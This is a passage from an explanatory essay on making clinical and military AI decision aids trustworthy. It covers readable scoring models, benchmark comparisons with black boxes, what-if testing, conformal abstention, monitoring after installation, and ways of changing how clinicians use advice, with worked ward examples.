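| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests and no other points has a total score of 2 and a risk of 73.1 per cent, about the same as the patient on the ward. But here anyone can see that the same record would give a risk of 50 per cent at age 25 and 26.9 per cent at 40.

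Good point values for a scoring system are hard to find. Rudin notes that rounding the weights of a logistic regression to whole numbers tends to produce inaccurate models. *FasterRisk* (2022) describes software that searches for whole-number points directly and produces a collection of good scoring systems within minutes. Experts can then choose among them, so a lung specialist could reject any system that deducted points for asthma.

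An additive model is more flexible. It draws a curve for each input and adds up the results, as in the later pneumonia work by Caruana and colleagues. But a purely additive model would fail on the ward. Suppose equal numbers of patients have each combination of test result and team, and engineers fit an additive model to them:

| Patient | Hospital formula | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 0.12 | 0.39 |
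| One fact, either one | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Both facts | 0.27 | 0.54 |

With the cut-off at 1/3, the additive model would send every patient to intensive care. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes the general problem that additive models lose accuracy when interactions among many inputs dominate. Here, one extra term for the pair of inputs would restore all four scores, and the doctor could read them in a small table. If the outcome depended on a combination of six inputs, a table that small would not help.

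Even a readable model leaves open whether acting on a driver would help the patient, as the asthma pattern showed.

### What readable models cost in accuracy

In 2018, Rudin called the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns. She reports that three if-then rules based on age, sex and prior offences predicted arrests in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, using far fewer inputs. That is a good argument against buying COMPAS, but neither model may be good enough to decide who goes to prison.

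*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and colleagues, likewise holds that readable models do not generally lose accuracy. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. It recommends starting with a simple model and measuring how much each increase in complexity improves performance.

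Recent results are less favourable to readable models. TabArena, a public benchmark, compares methods on 51 tables and gives each an Elo rating, the system used for chess players. As *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains, the difference between two ratings determines how often one method should beat the other, and a standard random forest has a rating of 1,000. On the usual Elo scale, a method with a lead of *d* points should win on a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the tables. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the ranking from October 2026, from which the last column follows:

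| Method | Rating | Expected wins against the additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, the highest-rated black box | 1,957 | 98% |
| XGBoost, an established black box | 1,359 | 65% |
| Explainable boosting machine, an additive model | 1,254 | |
| Linear model | 988 | 18% |

All of these except Kumo-Tabular are versions that the benchmark's operators tuned and combined from several fits. The leaders are now tabular foundation models, large networks pretrained on many other tables that predict a new case from labelled examples. In the ranking that *TabArena* (2025) published, the best method was only 123 points ahead of XGBoost, but by October 2026 the lead was almost 600. Rudin's claim was reasonable for the black boxes of 2018, but it no longer describes the best ones.

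A rating reflects how often a method wins, not by how much, so a 98 per cent chance of winning need not mean many fewer mistakes. The benchmark also measures each method's average gap to the best result on each table, which was 20.6 per cent for the additive model, 17.8 per cent for XGBoost and 4.4 per cent for Kumo-Tabular. If these figures are shares of the remaining error, switching from an additive model with an AUROC of 0.85 to the best method could raise the AUROC by about 0.03. That would matter to some patients, but a hospital might accept the lower AUROC to learn what drives the score.

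The new models' predictions can also degrade silently when examples are mislabelled or outdated, as *TabAbax* acknowledges. This matters on a ward, where a list of specialists who are not there is one such example.

Results differ on other collections of tables. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), the explainable boosting machine had a better average rank than XGBoost on a set of regression problems, which involve predicting a quantity instead of a label. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven tables by macro F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. On one table, logistic regression reached 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716. On another, logistic regression reached 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974, but a decision tree, which is readable if it is small, reached 0.932.

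A hospital therefore has to run the comparison on its own records, and try more than one readable method. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 tables. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, predicted quantities best. For yes-or-no labels, like the hospital's, no method was consistently best, and a table's measurable features did not help predict which would do best. Methods that searched for especially compact models took much longer to train.

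The larger cost is skilled work, and suppliers have little reason to pay for it. Rudin points out that a company cannot easily charge for each prediction if customers can calculate it by hand. She suggests banning black boxes from high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least requiring sellers to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. A hospital could require such a report in its purchase contract without waiting for a law. Using a readable model may also improve accuracy, since people can correct the data when they see how the model uses them. In Rudin's project on power failures in New York, algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set, and her team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data.

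### Images and text

Images and text lack the columns with obvious meanings that a table has, so designers have to build interpretable parts into the model. *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes two designs. A prototype model compares patches of an image with typical patches it learned for each label. A concept bottleneck model first estimates concepts a doctor would recognise, such as fluid in the lung, then calculates the label from those estimates alone. A doctor who disagrees about the fluid can change that estimate and see the new result.

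Both designs can look more readable than they are. The prototypes may not match anything people recognise as a single thing, and the concept values may carry information that their labels don't show, which researchers call leakage. Rudin describes a network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine, not the patient's condition. In a bottleneck model, a value labelled "fluid in the lung" could rise slightly whenever that word appeared, so the doctor would see a medical concept even though the type of machine was still influencing the prediction.

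*Interpretable Machine Learning* claims that readable models can solve even the hardest image benchmarks, but at least one recent attempt with text lost a great deal of accuracy. *ProtoSemImage* (2026) tested a prototype model that classified 69.8 per cent of film reviews correctly, against 84.9 per cent for ordinary networks. When sorting messages into 20 topics, it got 17.8 per cent right, against 57.2 per cent. The model is unusual because it compresses each text into a small coloured image. On the reviews, however, the loss came from matching each text to a typical example, the step meant to make the model readable. A model that used the same images without prototypes reached 85.1 per cent.

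### What-if testing

If the hospital keeps its black box, staff can still change an entry in a copy of the record and rerun the classifier, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. This directly measures how sensitive the output is to that entry. Staff need the supplier's permission to run extra cases, but not access to the parameters.

Whether a fact raises or lowers the score can depend on which patient record an engineer starts from. If the patient has neither an abnormal test nor a specialist team, adding either one raises the score, and the engineer might tell the wards that both facts raise it. But if the patient has both, removing either one raises the score, so each fact lowers it. The software should therefore start from the record of the patient being treated, and a general leaflet about how the model uses each fact is no substitute.

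On Saturday, the screen could have shown "Stay, 0.27. Without the specialist team: 0.73, transfer", and the doctor would have known to check the rota.

Single changes are not enough, as the two facts show, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 40 yes-or-no inputs there are:

- 40 single changes
- 780 pairs of changes
- 9,880 sets of three
- about 1.1 trillion possible records in all (2^40)

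At 1,000 runs a second, testing the single changes and pairs would take less than a second, and testing the sets of three would take about 10 seconds more. Testing all the records would take almost 35 years. A test can show that a particular change would reverse the option, but if no reversal is found, an untried combination may still produce one.

Many of the combinations are also impossible or absurd, such as a newborn with a history of smoking, but the classifier will score them anyway. A clinician has to remove these and choose the steps by which to vary continuous inputs such as pulse. The doctor then needs a short list, so the screen could show only changes that move the score across the cut-off, starting with those that depend on entries likely to be out of date.

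For a language model, a tester would delete or change one fact in the prompt and compare the recommendations over several runs. Ten runs for each of 40 facts would require 400 answers, which is feasible before a purchase but difficult during a night shift.

### Letting the system abstain

A supplier can also let a system decline to answer. Conformal prediction is a procedure for deciding when it should do so. With a target of 90 per cent, it works as follows:

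1. The engineers set aside 200 past patients whom they did not use to fit the classifier.
2. For each patient they calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to what actually happened.
3. They sort the 200 error scores from smallest to largest and find position (200 + 1) × 0.9 = 180.9, which they round up to 181. The 181st smallest error score becomes the limit.
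4. For a new patient, the system keeps every label whose error score would not exceed the limit. If only one label remains, the screen displays it. If both remain, the system abstains.

The guarantee follows from counting. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 200, their error score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places when all the scores are ranked. The score is within the limit in at least 181 of those places, so the system keeps the true label at least 90 per cent of the time.

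Suppose the 200 patients include 50 with each combination of test and team, and that they deteriorate about as often as the hospital formula predicts:

| Patient | Score | Deteriorated (error score) | Did not (error score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 0.12 | 6 (0.88) | 44 (0.12) |
| Abnormal test only | 0.73 | 37 (0.27) | 13 (0.73) |
| Team only | 0.73 | 37 (0.27) | 13 (0.73) |
| Both facts | 0.27 | 13 (0.73) | 37 (0.27) |

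Sorted from lowest to highest, the error scores are 44 of 0.12, 111 of 0.27, 39 of 0.73 and 6 of 0.88, so the 181st is 0.73. The system therefore keeps both labels for everyone with a score of 0.27 or 0.73, and abstains for three-quarters of the patients. It gives a definite answer, "will not deteriorate", only to the 50 patients with neither fact. Six of them deteriorated, so its definite answers are right 88 per cent of the time, below the target. The guarantee still holds because an abstention keeps both labels and so always counts as correct.

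With a target of 75 per cent, the limit would be the 151st error score, 0.27. The system would answer for every patient and be right about 155 of the 200. But on Saturdays it would answer "will not deteriorate" for patients with both facts, although 73 in 100 of them do. Because the team is absent, these patients differ from the 200, so the guarantee no longer applies, and the procedure does not detect this.

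Even without such a shift, the guarantee is an average over all patients. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a prediction that a patient has disease B or D, and describes this as a 95 per cent probability for that patient. This repeats the mistake of treating a fact about a group as a fact about one of its members. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) covers cases with many rare labels, where results can be good on average but very poor for some labels. In simulations, its adjusted procedure improved the worst results and made the best ones slightly worse.

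Abstention can also remove useful information. With the cut-off at 1/3, the ward patient with a score of 0.73 should clearly move to intensive care, but with a target of 90 per cent the doctor would see only that the system had abstained. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no settled account of how a person should use a set of labels. Displaying the score as well may be better.

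Tests with people give mixed results. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with prediction sets that grew when the model was unsure than with sets of a fixed size. That comparison does not show whether either kind of set is better than a plain probability.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested abstention on 259 clinicians who treated invented versions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. For the conditions where the model was mostly wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62 per cent of the time without AI and 50 per cent when they saw its predictions. When the system withheld those predictions and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician, accuracy partly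 recovered. But clinicians then left more patients who needed treatment untreated than they did without AI, especially if they had not used AI at work before. Some may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this.

The experiment also made the method look better than it is, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, while a real system would have to guess which of its predictions were wrong. Still, there is a case for hiding weak advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a study of 227 radiologists, in which uncertain AI advice made their performance worse. He proposed that AI read the cases it is confident about, and that doctors see its advice on the others only when they are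 unsure themselves. That would work only if the system's confidence was well founded, which the hospital would have to check.

### Checks on site

Before using a system, a hospital can run it on its own past patients and compare the options with what happened. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, show why the overall result is not enough. They examined a model that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Using records of 6,928 patients, they estimated that its recommendations would have led to better outcomes overall than the doctors' own decisions. But the estimate slightly favoured the doctors in complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, which are the cases where doctors most want help.

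The check has to continue after installation, because rotas, equipment and patients change. Patients who stay on the ward are the easiest to monitor, since no transfer has altered their outcome. Suppose five patients with "Stay, 0.27" remain on the ward one weekend and four of them deteriorate. If the risk were 0.27, four or more would deteriorate only about 2 per cent of the time, so that one weekend would justify calling the supplier. But a hospital that monitored 20 such groups would get at least one false alarm on about a third of weekends, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

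Some checks take much less work. In Minab, a date beside the site's classification could have shown staff how old the judgement was. In the case of the Chinese ship, commanders would have had a reason to look for confirmation before aircraft took off if the finding had been labelled as a chatbot's and had come with a list of the documents behind it. *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a training case developed with the British defence ministry's research laboratory, describes a fictional strike that kills civilians because the data on their movements were wrong. It recommends that such a system point out the limits of its data, present alternative courses of action and encourage commanders to pause. The suggestions are sensible, but an invented case can't show that they work.

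It is unclear how much a label changes behaviour. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists reviewed mammograms after a first reading by either a colleague or an AI system. The odds that they overturned a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. This is encouraging but weak evidence about the label itself, because AI and human readers may make different kinds of mistake, some of which are easier to spot. A label may also lose its effect once it appears on every report.

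Armed forces cannot collect outcomes as easily as hospitals can, so they depend more on rules about who may use a system and where. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which a decision aid is allowed, and that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination. Units would renew their certification regularly, and a designated officer would record flaws and mistakes. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argue that commanders need to understand their systems well enough to challenge them, and that this requires changing the organisation as well as the technology. Both proposals require staff time, which the planners of the Minab strike had cut.

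### Changing how people decide

A hospital can also leave the system alone and change when doctors see the option. The simplest rule is that they examine the patient and record a judgement first. Psychologists call such a rule a cognitive forcing function, because it interrupts automatic acceptance. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several in 2021, including one that made people decide before seeing the advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises the results as showing that forcing functions reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people found the rules that worked best the most frustrating, so busy staff may look for ways round them.

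However, *AI Watchdog* also cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They failed particularly with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need such rules most.

If the system is good, recording a judgement before seeing its output can even be a handicap. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial in which clinicians scored 85 per cent when they saw an AI's opinion first, 82 per cent when they gave their own first, and 75 per cent with conventional resources only. The three-point difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI scored 87 per cent alone, so anything that made clinicians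 keep their own answers was likely to lower their scores. With a worse system, keeping their own answers would protect patients. In either case, the recorded judgement would help a later inquiry.

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposes a larger change. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes his objection to systems that "recommend and defend" one answer. He wants the system to present evidence for and against each possibility and leave the choice to the person. On the ward, the screen might list the abnormal blood test in favour of a transfer and the specialist team against it, without recommending either choice. That would have helped on Saturday if the doctor knew that the team was away. But the system must still determine which facts count for and against each possibility, and for a black box this relies on the same attribution methods that gave the team +0.075.

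Experiments have given mixed results on whether the format helps. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared it with ordinary recommendations and with explanations alone, and measured over-reliance and under-reliance. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports that people in that experiment made better decisions without taking longer. In its own experiment, however, participants had to ask for the evidence. Few made much use of it, and participants' decisions did not improve significantly. A hospital that adopts the format should display the evidence by default.

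Sivaraman and colleagues tested a related assumption, that people think more independently when a system is less prescriptive. In late 2025, they gave 228 American critical care physicians complex sepsis cases with one of three kinds of advice, and a panel of experts rated the treatments that the physicians chose:

| Advice | Best treatments chosen | If physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
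| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three groups differed significantly from physicians without advice, but those given a single recommendation did significantly better than those given options to avoid. The recommendations were often poor, and physicians improved on them, frequently by choosing a treatment close to the recommended one. Some wrote that the advice had made them reconsider the patient. Several who saw a list of options found it confusing when the options conflicted. These were written cases with no patient at risk, and physicians spent a median of less than two minutes on each. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that vaguer advice makes people more careful.

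A doctor who doubts an option can look for evidence that does not come from the system's data. A second classifier fitted to the same records would probably repeat the first one's errors, whereas a new blood sample or a look at the patient might not. A score of 0.73 means odds of 0.73 / 0.27, or 2.7, and the cut-off of 1/3 means odds of 0.5. So to justify keeping the patient on the ward, the doctor would need a finding, not already included in the score, that is at least 5.4 times as common in similar patients who recover as in those who deteriorate. A vague impression that the patient looks well would rarely be enough, but discovering that someone had entered another patient's blood result would be.

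All of this takes time. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. If doctors cannot check every option in a night, the hospital has to display fewer options, make each one quicker to check, or add staff. It can also ask for one line of reasons whether the doctor agrees or disagrees with the classifier, so that disagreeing takes no extra writing.
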